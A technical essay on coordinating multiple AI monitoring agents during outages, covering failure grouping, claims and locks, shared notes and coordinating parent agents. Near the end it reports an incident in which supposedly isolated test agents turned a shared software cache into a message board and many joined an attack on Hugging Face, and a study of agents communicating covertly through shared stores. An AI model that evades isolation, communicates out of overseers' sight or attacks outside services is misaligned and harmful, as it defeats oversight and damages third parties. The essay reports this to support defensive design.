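ProbeAgent, which Huang and colleagues built, applies a stricter check to each group. They tested it on 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, on tasks such as editing code and working with spreadsheets. Similar outcomes often had different causes. For example, a report might be missing because the agent never tried to save it or because the save failed.

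The system groups the failures in five steps:

1. A language model explains each failure, including what the agent did wrong, what triggered the error and what would have corrected it.
2. The system converts each explanation into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are.
3. It links very similar pairs and rejects very different ones. For pairs in between, it asks a language model whether the cause is the same, but only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours.
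4. It then checks each connected group. The average similarity within the group must exceed the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. If it doesn't, the system removes the weakest links until the group breaks apart, then checks the pieces.
5. A language model describes the error that each group has in common. The system accepts the description only if it fits every member and excludes the most similar outsiders.

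This produced 565 groups, the largest with 15 failures, and 536 accepted descriptions. To test the descriptions, Huang and colleagues held back a quarter of the failures and had the system assign them to groups. A language model agreed with 88.5% of the assignments. In the smaller set of 961 failures, with a different margin, agreement was 91.8% with the group check and 78.0% without it. The pairwise questions in the third step made little difference. The full method used 7,449 pairwise judgements from a model to reach 91.8%, while a version with a single similarity limit and no pairwise judgements reached 92.1%.

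Two people also reviewed 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups. The other 17% seemed to fit too, which may mean that in those cases the two groups had the same cause.

These results measure false merges better than missed links. The average group had only about two failures, and agreement counts only the failures that the system assigned to a group. A method could still score well if it split one cause into five small groups, which would lead to four duplicate investigations.

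### Opening, extending, splitting and closing incidents

Monitors raise concerns at different times, so a company has to group them while an outage is still developing. The first concern can open an incident, but the company then needs a rule for how far to look for others. *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (2026) starts from the affected locations and collects signals within a chosen number of network connections and minutes. Wider limits capture more context but also more unrelated signals.

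Fixed periods of time can divide an incident. *BSODiag* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for diagnosing large server outages at Alibaba, tested on 68 outages with more than a million alerts. The system first merges failures of the same type on similar devices if they occur in the same five-minute period. If such periods began at 10:00 and 10:05 in the invented example, the first four credential concerns would fall in one period and the other four in the next. This division need not be final, because the system later connects the merged events in a graph of likely causes. Its main result, a score of 87.5% for its top three suggestions, measures how well it finds root causes, not how well it groups failures.

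A rolling period avoids a fixed boundary but can chain unrelated concerns into one incident. Suppose an incident stays open until five minutes pass without a new concern. If unrelated concerns arrive at random, about one a minute, the average incident will collect 148 of them and last more than two hours. Timing can suggest which concerns to compare, but a new concern should join an incident only if other evidence connects it to several members or to a good representative.

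When a system adds a concern to an incident, it should keep that concern's evidence, including the original measurements, the time and the reason for the link. Microsoft kept the memory copies from operating-system crashes for six months, so it could sort the affected reports again whenever it improved its rules. Re-sorting usually moved less than 2% of a month's crashes to a new bucket, and never more than 4%. Microsoft could not have made these corrections if it had kept only a count for each bucket.

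Each concern merged into an incident also needs its own test of recovery. In the invented example, an engineer who combined the two picture concerns might check only that new pictures upload, then close the incident while the disk was still failing. If the disk concern kept its own test, which opens a stored picture, that test would still fail after someone renewed the credential, and the engineer would know to split the incident.

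Engineers at Alibaba found a second fault of this kind during a real outage. The root cause was a power failure, but an ageing network switch had also become less tolerant of heat and kept restarting. Duan and colleagues point out that the switch would still need replacing after the power was restored.

An engineer should therefore split an incident when a repair clears some concerns and not others, unless the others have a good reason to clear later, such as a backlog of unsent email. A split may also be needed before any repair, for example if someone finds that stored pictures began to fail before the credential expired. The recorded reasons for each link show which other concerns to reconsider. For example, if five concerns joined because they resembled the disk concern, they may belong with it in the new incident. The company should close an incident only when every concern in it has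 passed its own test.

### Scoring a grouping

The usual scores for a grouping are *pairwise precision* and *pairwise recall*, which treat every two concerns in the same incident as a suggested link. The number of investigations the grouping saves and the number of faults it hides are closer to what a company cares about. A fault is hidden if all its concerns are in incidents that engineers will attribute to something else.

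The table scores five groupings of the nine concerns. Without any grouping, the monitors would run nine investigations.

| Grouping | Precision | Recall | Investigations saved | Faults hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight credential concerns together, disk separate (correct) | 100% | 100% | 7 | 0 |
| Payments and disk each separate, the other seven together | 100% | 75% | 6 | 0 |
| Credential concerns in two groups of four, disk separate | 100% | 43% | 6 | 0 |
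| All nine together | 78% | 100% | 8 | 1 |
| All nine separate | none to score | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second and third groupings have very different recall, but each leads to one unnecessary investigation. Putting all nine concerns in one group avoids the most investigations, including the one that would have found the disk fault. If hiding a fault is ten times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, this grouping is worse than no grouping, which leads to only seven unnecessary investigations.

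Pairwise scores also give large incidents too much weight. An incident with 50 concerns has 1,225 pairs, while an incident with two has one. If a method groups the large incident correctly but fails to link the two concerns in each of ten small ones, its recall is still 99%, even though it causes ten duplicate investigations. If it adds one unrelated concern to the large incident, its precision falls only to 96%, even though it may have hidden a separate fault.

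The number of alerts a method removes can be misleading for the same reason. Yu and colleagues' noise filter removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts at the internet company they studied. A clustering method that kept only the most central alert in each group removed nearly as many, between 89% and 91%, but it discarded some that engineers needed to identify real failures.

To calculate any of these scores except the count of alerts removed, a company has to know which concerns came from the same fault. It can learn this by recording which repair cleared each concern, as Klees and colleagues used later fixes to sort their crashes. The company's records will be less certain, because engineers can't replay an outage against 812 versions of the system, as that study did with its crashes.

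## Claims, locks and shared notes

If monitors can all read and write in one shared place, such as a folder or a list, they can avoid some duplicate work without anyone collecting and grouping their concerns. Before investigating, a monitor writes a *claim*, a visible record that it has taken a task, so that others leave the task alone. A *lock* is a claim that software enforces by refusing a second claim on the same task. Anthropic says that members of Claude Code's agent teams, for example, claim work from a shared task list.

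### How a claim works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The monitor writes a claim with its own name, the task and the time.
2. It checks whether another monitor claimed the task first. If so, it withdraws and adds its evidence to the earlier claim.
3. Otherwise, it investigates.
4. It publishes what it found, including the causes it ruled out.
5. It releases the claim.

A monitor writes its claim before checking for others, and publishes its findings before releasing the claim. If monitors checked first, two could check in the same second, find nothing and both start work. If a monitor released its claim before publishing, another could take the task in between and repeat it.

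An *atomic* write is safer because it combines the check and the claim in one operation that nothing can interrupt. Most operating systems, for instance, let a program create a file on the condition that no file of that name exists. If two monitors try to create the same file at once, one succeeds and the other gets an error. Programmers can also build atomic claims from everyday tools. *Experiments in Agentic AI for Science* (2026) describes a system whose agents lock a job by putting its identifier and the time in the title of a temporary worksheet in a Google spreadsheet, where Google's servers make the lock atomic.

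Claims are harder to make atomic when each agent has its own copy of the shared record and changes take time to spread. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system for coding agents in which an agent writes its claim, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the record again. If two agents have claimed the same task, a fixed rule picks the same winner in every copy, and an agent proceeds only if its own name is still on the task. But 50 milliseconds is also the median time the paper reports for a change to reach the other agents, and one change in twenty takes more than 200 milliseconds. An agent could read the record before a rival's claim arrives, so both would start. The wait needs to be longer than the slowest change is likely to take.

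### When the owner of a claim fails

If a monitor crashes while it holds a claim, the others will keep leaving the task uninvestigated. Claims therefore need an expiry time. With a short one, a claim may lapse while its monitor is still working, while a long one leaves the fault unattended after a crash. Renewal solves most of this problem. If a working monitor renews its claim every twenty seconds, the expiry time can be one minute even when the investigation takes an hour.

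A monitor can keep working after its claim expires. Suppose the sign-in monitor stalls, the payments monitor takes over its claim, and the sign-in monitor then resumes. Both may renew the credential, and the second renewal may cancel the first. Immediately before any repair, a monitor should therefore check that it still holds the claim. For more safety, the company can give each new holder of the claim a new number, and the system that issues credentials can reject requests with an old number.

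Language models can be bad at managing locks themselves. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, a coding tool company, tried to have agents of equal status coordinate through one shared file. Agents held the lock too long or didn't release it, failed while holding it, and changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor later reported that more prompting didn't help.

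A single lock covered the whole file, so agents with unrelated tasks probably spent much of their time waiting for each other. Separate claims for each task would avoid this waiting. Ordinary software could also write, renew and release the claims, instead of relying on the model to do so.

Cursor replaced the lock with *optimistic concurrency control*, in which agents read freely but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust. It suits claims because a claim takes only a moment to write, so an agent whose write fails has wasted almost no work. When the method is applied to finished work, however, *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a single conflict at the final check discards everything an agent has done. Similarly, an investigator who doesn't learn of an earlier solution until publishing their own has already duplicated the whole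 investigation.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Claims worked well for part of a project that Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026. Carlini had sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. No parent agent assigned the work, and the agents could not message each other. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

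Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and shared changes through a central copy managed by git, a program that tracks versions of files. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`. Git rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to fetch the first one's claim before it could share its own. It then had to pick a different task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the central copy and deleted its claim. A new session with an empty context window then took the next task.

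This worked while the compiler was failing many tests, because each test was a separate piece of work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of up to five agents with twenty programming subtasks assigned in advance. Adding agents saved the most time when eighteen of the subtasks were independent, and saved almost no time when sixteen depended on each other. Once Carlini's compiler passed 99% of its tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

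The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini doesn't report what the agents wrote in their claims at this stage, but even perfect claims would only have left fifteen agents idle while one fixed the bug.

To give the agents different work, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel. A new test program compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, which narrowed down the source of the failure. Each agent could then fix different bugs in different files. Later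 the agents also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

A rough calculation shows why random selection helped. Suppose 20 files trigger bugs and each of the sixteen agents' compilers handles a random 5% of the kernel. The chance that at least one agent has a particular file is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, so the agents' selections together include about 11 of the 20 files. Some agents will still find the same bug, but they now have a file name to use in their claims.

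Engineers can divide the investigation of some outages in a similar way if they have a working version of the system. If a new release of the payments software fails and forty of its components have changed, each monitor could run a test copy with a few of the new components and the old versions of the rest.

### One fault under several names

A claim names a task. Two agents who pick the same failing test will probably give it the same name, but monitors that see different symptoms of one fault won't. In the invented example, the sign-in monitor would claim "users cannot sign in" and the payments monitor "card payments fail". None of the eight names would match, so a lock would grant every claim and all eight investigations would go ahead. A vague name such as "picture problems" could instead block useful work, because a claim made for the failed uploads could keep anyone from looking at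 the disk.

Separate tasks can also overlap. Pugachev compared parallel with sequential work in 600 runs, using up to five agents on six small web-programming tasks. The agents still produced clashing code, for example by declaring the same item twice. Pugachev estimates a rate of 5–10% from inspecting 60 runs, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the true rate is unclear. The parallel runs took 13% longer on average, partly because the agents wrote more code.

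One remedy is to include evidence in each claim, so that other monitors can test whether it concerns their own fault. Another is to claim the suspected cause as well as the symptom. If the company gives every credential, database and machine a standard identifier, monitors that start from different symptoms will use the same name once they suspect the same thing. The payments monitor's claim might look like this:

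| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner and expiry | Payments monitor, expires 10:07 unless renewed |
| Symptom | Card payments have failed since 10:02 |
| Evidence | The internal login was refused at 10:02 |
| Ruled out | Network fault |
| Now checking | Credential 12 |

If the invoices monitor later traces its missing totals to credential 12, it will find this claim and can wait for the result. It will already have spent time tracing its own symptom, but it won't repeat the diagnosis or the repair.

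Names are less of a problem for agents that start from the same alarm. *We Built a Production Debugging Agent That Finds the Right Root Cause* (Gündüz, 2026) describes such a system at HockeyStack, a sales-software company. Six to ten agents investigate one error together and claim parts of the work, such as comparing the error's start time with recent software releases. Gündüz, the company's chief executive, says that claiming tasks reduced duplicate work from about 40% to under 5%. The figure is unchecked, and Gündüz doesn't explain how the company measured duplication.

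### Claims that nobody reads in time

Even a well-named claim is useless if the other agent doesn't read it before starting. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CORAL, a framework in which agents choose their own experiments and share results and notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, an XML-parsing library, in assembly language, and each attempt was scored.

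Agent A raised the best score to 8.42, and agent B adopted that version as its starting point. Both then independently decided to add a check for duplicate attribute names. A submitted its version and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted nearly identical code and got the same score. B had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before A's submission.

Both agents noticed the duplication, and both chose the same next job, checking for misuse of certain reserved names. This time B posted a note to its teammates claiming the job, but A had last read the notes before then and missed the claim. A built the check and scored 9.79, and B then submitted its own version, which also scored 9.79. All four submissions came within 13 minutes.

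CORAL's records did not show the waste. CORAL compares each attempt with the version it started from, not with the best so far, so it marked both of B's submissions as improvements. A company that counted how many faults each monitor had solved would overlook wasted work in the same way.

This trace shows a weakness of claims that are only notes, since nothing prevented A from working on a job that B had claimed. But it comes from a single run, so it can't show how often such overlaps happen, and Zhang and colleagues use it to argue for their own system, in which a parent assigns the work.

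*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coordination depends on agents checking shared notes a second time. In each trial, four agents received short arithmetic tasks. Two of them had halves of the same calculation, so neither could finish without the other's result. All four could save notes in a shared store, but their instructions described it as part of their own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

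Agents running GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 trials when their instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only one without those words. A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got the same two results. The agents that each held half of a calculation all looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. Without the reminder, none of them listed its contents again after their partner had written to it. They also wrote to it less often, so there was less to find.

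Designers of monitors should make this second look automatic. The software that runs a monitor can check for new claims before the investigation starts, before each resource-intensive step and before any repair.

### The race window

Some duplication will remain because other monitors can start before the first claim becomes visible. Suppose *m* monitors detect a fault at independent random times spread evenly over a period *T*, and each claim becomes visible after a delay *w*. Assume for now that every monitor recognises a visible claim and stops. Let *r* = *w*/*T*, and measure time as a fraction of *T*.

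A monitor that detects the fault at time *x* will start an investigation unless another monitor detected it before *x* − *r*. If *x* is less than *r*, no claim can be visible yet, so the monitor always starts. Otherwise it starts only if the other *m* − 1 monitors all detect the fault after *x* − *r*, which has probability (1 − *x* + *r*)^(*m* − 1). Averaging over all values of *x* gives the probability that a particular monitor starts:

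*r* + (1 − *r*^*m*)/*m*

Multiplying this by *m* gives the expected number of investigations. Subtracting the one that the company needs leaves the expected number of duplicates:

*mr* − *r*^*m*

The second term is tiny unless the delay is nearly as long as the whole period, so for most purposes the number of duplicates is proportional to the delay. The table gives the results for eight monitors that detect a fault over ten minutes.

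| Delay before a claim is visible | Expected duplicates |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.13 |
| 30 seconds | 0.4 |
| 2 minutes | 1.6 |
| 5 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 minutes | 7 |

If all eight monitors detect a sudden fault within one minute, a ten-second delay produces about 1.3 duplicates instead of 0.13.

The delay includes both the time a claim takes to spread and the time since a monitor last checked for claims. The latter caused the second overlap in the CORAL trace. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks used AI agents to build a system that helps airlines handle disruption. The agents kept their plans with the shared code and continually sent in changes. Although nobody had designed them to, they began to skip any line of a plan that another agent had marked as in progress.

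The constant changes overloaded the software that builds and tests the code, so the engineers had the agents send changes less often. This cut off the steady flow of progress updates. Edwards-Alexander now recommends a separate channel for coordination, so that a decision about the code doesn't also delay the claims.

Recognising a claim can matter more than seeing it quickly. Suppose a claim becomes visible after ten seconds, but only half of the monitors that see it recognise that it covers the fault they detected. If each monitor compares its concern only with the first claim, the expected number of duplicates rises from 0.13 to about 3.6, more than twice the number for a two-minute delay with perfect recognition.

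### Choosing what to share

Once monitors know they are working on the same problem, they can share intermediate results as well as claims. In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested this with three teams of AI agents answering the same question in parallel. Without shared memory, the teams often repeated each other's web searches and calculations.

The researchers added a memory that all three teams could read. Each entry had a summary of 15–20 words and the full result of one step. The teams saw only the summaries by default, which kept their context windows from filling up, but they could open any full result. After each step, a small language model called the controller decided whether to save the result.

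The researchers trained the controller by trial and error because nobody could say in advance which results would be useful. They rewarded it when a run did better than other runs on the same question. They gave it an extra reward for saving a result that a team later opened, provided the final answer earned some points. They also penalized saving so that the controller would not keep everything.

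They tested the system on AssistantBench, which has 181 web tasks, and on 165 GAIA tasks that require several steps and tools. They trained the controller only on a separate set of 33 AssistantBench tasks. The table shows the results with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

| What the teams shared | AssistantBench score | Average time | GAIA score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
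| Every step | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
| Steps chosen by an untrained language model | 25.7% | 856 s | 45.8% | 853 s |
| Steps chosen by the trained controller | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 792 s |

The controller reduced the average time by 37% on AssistantBench and 21% on GAIA compared with no sharing. The paper reports larger reductions, apparently because it divides the time saved by the average of the two times instead of by the original time.

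The improvement in accuracy is less certain. On GAIA it amounts to two more correct answers out of 165. The gain was larger with a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose GAIA score rose from 24.8% to 30.4%.

The controller was also less selective than its purpose suggests, saving 85% of the steps. The untrained model saved 44% and did worse, so leaving out the right steps may matter more than keeping the memory small. The teams still opened only about a fifth of what the controller saved.

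These teams knew from the start that they had the same question, but isolated monitors don't know whether they share a fault. The results therefore suggest how much time monitors could save by sharing once someone has linked their concerns.

### What visibility costs

A monitor that reads another's theory may stop looking for alternatives, an effect called *anchoring*. Gündüz says this happened at HockeyStack when agents shared their full reasoning. If the log agent blamed a memory leak, the agent examining performance measurements would look for evidence of one and ignore other unusual readings. The log agent was wrong about 30% of the time.

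The company then had agents share findings without explanations, for example that memory failures had risen to 3.2 times their usual rate at 14:23. Gündüz reports a significant improvement in accuracy but gives no figure. The new records still list software releases that coincided with the trouble, so they can suggest a cause.

Claims on suspected causes create the same risk. A claim such as "Now checking credential 12" prevents duplicate work because it reveals what the payments monitor suspects. That is acceptable when the company wants a single investigation, but if it has ordered an independent second one, it should hide such claims from the second investigator.

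Shared notes can also distract monitors, as the lower scores for sharing every step suggest, and reading them takes time. If each monitor posts one note a minute and reads everyone else's, eight monitors read 56 notes a minute in total, and eighty read 6,320.

A shared store can let agents communicate when their designers think they are isolated. In November 2026, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave two GPT-6 Astra agents half a calculation each, and compared a shared store with private ones that looked the same to the agents. The agents never both gave the correct answer with private stores, but they did in 49 of 50 trials with the shared store, and in 47 of 50 in the second researcher's version.

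An incident in July 2026 prompted the research. Agents in OpenAI's test environments were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they discovered that they shared a store of downloaded software and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A shared cache or scratch folder is a problem for a company that wants independent investigations, even if no agent misuses it. One monitor may find another's conclusion there and repeat it, and the company would mistake the copy for confirmation. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating such stores, giving each agent its own area within any store that agents must share, and logging what agents do there.

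Separate areas also prevent agents from overwriting each other's notes. In one trial, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result as `eighth_term`. The first saved 52 but read back the other's 77. It recognised the mistake and submitted 52, but a monitor that saved its findings under a common name like "error rate" might not notice that the number it read back came from another service. A log would show which monitor wrote the number, and whether a monitor that agreed with another had read the other's notes first.

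## A coordinating parent

With claims and shared notes, each monitor still has to recognise that another monitor's concern comes from the same fault. A *coordinating parent* is an agent that can take over that job by receiving concerns from several monitors, linking them and assigning the work. The monitors can stay isolated from each other because only the parent reads all their findings.

### The parent's cycle

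The parent repeats six steps while any incident is open:

1. It receives concerns from the monitors, all in the same format.
2. It compares each new concern with the open incidents. It then links the concern to one of them, opens a new incident or asks the monitor for a missing fact.
3. It names one lead investigator for each incident.
4. It pauses the incident's other monitors or gives them different work.
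5. It passes on evidence to the monitors that need it.
6. It reopens a concern or splits an incident when new evidence contradicts a link.

The monitor closest to the suspected fault on the dependency map is a better lead than the one that reported first, as long as it has access to the necessary logs and tools. The first report may come from a service far from the fault that has a stricter alarm limit. If suspicion moves to a database that the lead can't inspect, the parent should hand the case and its notes to the database's monitor.

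A paused monitor stops looking for the cause but keeps watching its service. The parent may also ask it to check a single fact, test a rival explanation or limit the damage, for example by telling customers that payments are down.

### What a concern has to include

The parent can link concerns using only the evidence that monitors send. The table shows a record that the payments monitor in the invented example might send, and how the parent could use each field.

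| Field | Payments monitor's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Card payments fail | Judging the harm to users |
| Measurement | 0% of payments succeed, normally 98% | Finding other alarms on the same measurement |
| Times | First failure 10:02:05, concern recorded 10:02:40 | Putting failures in order |
| Raw evidence | Internal login refused at 10:02:04, log attached | Comparing exact errors |
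| Dependencies | Credential 12, payments database, internal network | Finding a common cause |
| Recent changes | None today | Finding a common trigger |
| Ruled out | Network fault, because a test connection worked | Sparing others the same test |
| Suspected cause | Credential 12, low confidence | Choosing the next check |
| Actions taken | None | Telling a repair from a coincidence |
| Recovery test | Make a small test payment | Deciding when to close the concern |

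The suspected cause needs its own field so that the parent can withhold it from an independent second investigator while passing on the evidence.

The "ruled out" field should include the test and its result, because a test that crashed or timed out rules out nothing. The research system that Zhang and colleagues built similarly separates ideas that ran correctly but didn't help from ideas whose code never worked.

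### The expired credential with a parent

At 10:01 the sign-in monitor reports that users can't sign in and that an internal login failed. The parent opens an incident and makes this monitor the lead. The payments record arrives at 10:02. Both services use credential 12 and both logs contain a refused login, so the parent links the concerns and pauses the payments monitor. It also tells the lead that the payments monitor has ruled out a network fault. At 10:03 the parent adds the failed picture uploads to the incident on similar evidence.

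At 10:04, the search monitor reports only that results leave out recent items, which doesn't suggest a login problem. The parent asks it to look up why the last update of the search index failed. The monitor finds a refused login in the update log, and the parent adds its concern to the incident. The parent asks similar questions to connect the email, invoices, website and support assistant concerns as they arrive.

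At 10:06 the pictures monitor reports that some stored pictures do not open. The same service is already part of the credential incident, but this record contains read errors from one disk and no refused login. The parent therefore opens a second incident. The pictures monitor can lead it immediately because the parent has paused that monitor's work on the failed uploads.

The sign-in monitor renews the credential at 10:20, and the parent has every monitor run its recovery tests. The tests for the eight credential concerns pass, so the parent closes the credential incident while work on the disk continues.

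Suppose a full investigation takes 20 minutes and a short check takes two. Nine separate investigations would take 180 minutes of the monitors' time, while two investigations and seven checks would take 54. This saving depends on each log recording the refused login. If the search log had contained only "update failed", the parent would have had to link that concern on weaker evidence, using an odds test, or let the search monitor continue.

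### Aircraft, ghosts and shared plans

By the early 1980s, researchers were studying coordination between agents with partial views. *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) described a simulated network for experiments on this problem, in which researchers could vary the errors in the agents' data, the agents' skill and the communication channels between them.

In the "functionally accurate, cooperative" (FA/C) approach, agents exchange tentative results and correct them together. *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) gives an example with two agents that track aircraft by sound. Their regions overlap, but each agent receives data only from its own sensor.

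An aircraft crosses agent A's region and enters agent B's. Agent A's sensor detects it at times 1 to 3 but misses it at times 4 and 5. From time 4 to time 7, the sensor also picks up reflections of the aircraft's sound. Agent A combines the real signals and the reflections into one track and concludes that the whole track is a "ghost", with no aircraft there. Agent B detects the real aircraft from time 5 but has too few readings to be confident.

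Once agent B shares its part of the track, agent A can infer that its sensor missed two readings. It reassigns its first three readings to the aircraft and treats the rest as reflections of it. Choosing the more confident agent's answer would not produce this result, because each agent's data changes the meaning of the other's. A parent should likewise be ready to reinterpret old concerns when a new one arrives.

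Lesser lists redundant results among the effects of poor coordination. In the aircraft example, both agents could work out the same stretch of track where their regions overlap. Agents may also produce results that the group no longer needs, or have nothing useful to do. Coordination is difficult partly because each agent's information about what the others are doing may be incomplete or out of date.

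When agents exchange results, they can avoid repeating finished work, but two agents may already have started the same task. In *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers* (Durfee and Lesser, 1987), agents also exchanged their local plans and combined them into *partial global plans*, which set out how they would work together. An agent could then see an overlap before anyone had done the work twice. The experiments illustrated better cooperation, though in a simulated network far simpler than a modern cloud service.

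Telling every monitor about each change of plan takes time, so a coordinating parent has to choose when to revise the plan and when to let the monitors keep working from one that is slightly out of date. Durfee and Lesser, in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, studied this choice for agents with a joint plan. If the lead needs two more minutes to read a log, the other monitors can continue as they are. But if the lead finds that credential 12 is still valid, the parent should reconsider every link that relied on it.

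### Isolated workers and an Advisor

Stateless Language Agents, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, has a modern version of the parent. An agent called the Advisor assigns experiments to agents called Workers, usually three of them, which try to improve a piece of software. File restrictions prevent the Workers from reading each other's files, and every agent starts each session with an empty context window. Ordinary software keeps the full record of what the agents have tried.

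In each round, this software gives the Advisor the best solution so far and a summary of recent attempts by all the Workers. The Advisor then assigns each Worker one experiment. The Worker attempts it three times, and a separate program scores each attempt.

The researchers tested the parts of this design by removing them one at a time. They resumed earlier runs from saved points and let each version use another 100 million *tokens*, the units of text that a language model processes. One task was to make a short program run in fewer processor cycles. The other was the libexpat rewrite that the CORAL agents also attempted. The table shows how much less progress the system made without each part, averaged over three runs.

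| Part removed | Short program, earlier start | Short program, later start | libexpat, earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Advisor's assignments | 11% less | 46% less | 84% less |
| Isolation between Workers | 43% less | 17% less | 75% less |
| The Advisor's summary | 23% less | 69% less | 72% less |

In another test from a later point in the libexpat task, removing assignments reduced progress by 53%. The libexpat results are the most convincing evidence for assignments. On the short program, the 11% loss was less than three cycles, about as large as the usual variation between runs.

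Workers made less progress without isolation, even though they could read the full record and each other's current solutions. In one full-length run without it, the program finished at 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for three runs of the complete system. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to unfocused contexts. Reading the extra material also used tokens that the Workers could have spent on experiments.

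The records of the libexpat runs show that Workers without assignments duplicated each other's work. In one round, the Advisor proposed three different jobs, but the software withheld the proposals. All three Workers then added the same text-decoding feature, and none improved the score. The same thing happened in the other two runs. Later, two Workers submitted files identical except for one label.

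Assigning work also let the Advisor build on what one Worker had learned. After a Worker raised the score to 18.99 by improving how the library handled names, the Advisor asked another to extend that change while the rest worked elsewhere. The score then rose to 19.64.

The Advisor used 0.24% of all tokens on the short program and 0.51% on libexpat. Its share of the cost was higher, at 1.2% and 2.3%, because it could reuse less already-processed text, which is cheaper to read again. The coordinator in SwarmResearch, a rival system, keeps one conversation going throughout the run, and it used 8–11% of the tokens. Starting afresh from a short summary, as the Advisor does, seems to make coordination much cheaper.

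These were all optimisation tasks with an automatic score, whereas an investigator in an outage may not know whether a diagnosis is right until someone attempts a repair. The Workers also had the same goal from the start, so the Advisor never had to decide whether two different symptoms had one cause. Apart from the tests in the table and one set of comparisons on the short program, most configurations had only one run because long runs are expensive. The results support using a parent to divide known work, but they don't measure how well a parent recognises a shared fault.

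### Instructions that prevent overlap

A parent can also cause duplication if its assignments are vague. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel. At first the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

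The developers changed the lead agent's instructions so that it gave each subagent four things:

- an objective
- a format for the answer
- guidance on which tools and sources to use
- clear limits on the task

They also added rules for how much effort to spend, because early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. Looking up a simple fact now took one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might take two to four subagents, and complex research might take more than ten with separate responsibilities.

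Anthropic doesn't report how much duplication these changes removed. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's own research test. But part of that gain probably came from using more tokens. Systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many.

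The same four elements would make a parent's request to a monitor more precise. If asked to "look into the search problem," the monitor could start a full investigation. A better request would be: "Find out why the 10:00 index update failed. Read only the update log from 09:55 to 10:05. Return the first error and its time. Do not restart anything or test the credential, because the sign-in monitor is doing that."

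### Signals too weak for any one monitor

A parent can sometimes detect a fault before any single monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. A *z-score* is the number of standard deviations a reading is above its normal average. Suppose each monitor raises an alarm at a z-score of 3, and nine monitors all have readings of 1.1. If readings follow a normal distribution, one at least this high occurs by chance about one time in seven, so none of the readings is concerning on its own.

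The parent can add the nine scores and divide by the standard deviation of their sum. If *n* monitors each have a score of *z*, and any two monitors' normal variations have a correlation of *ρ*, the combined score is

*nz*/√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the readings are independent, the combined score is 9.9 divided by 3, or 3.3, which is above the alarm limit even though none of the nine readings is close to it. With a correlation of 0.3, the combined score is only about 1.8.

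| Correlation | Combined score | Chance of a score this high without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 in 140 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 in 12 |

Adding more monitors helps little when their readings are correlated, as with investigators who make the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.3, monitors with readings of 1.1 can't produce a combined score above about 2.0, however many there are. Readings from one company are often correlated because a busy hour slows every service at once. The parent can measure this correlation on days without faults. It can also compare each reading with what is normal for the current traffic, which should remove some of the shared variation.

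Monitors have to send the parent their ordinary readings as well as their concerns for this to work. Suppose the company has 100 monitors and only those with readings above 1.1 report to the parent. About 14 would have readings that high by chance on a normal day, but without the other readings, the parent may mistake nine reports for a pattern. Healthy readings also help locate a fault. If one service uses the same network as the failing ones but has its own credential and works normally, a network fault becomes less likely.

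Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A parent that checks independent readings once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so a combined score of 3.3 or more would appear by chance about once every day and a half. When it sees such a score, the parent should therefore run a quick check before opening a full investigation.

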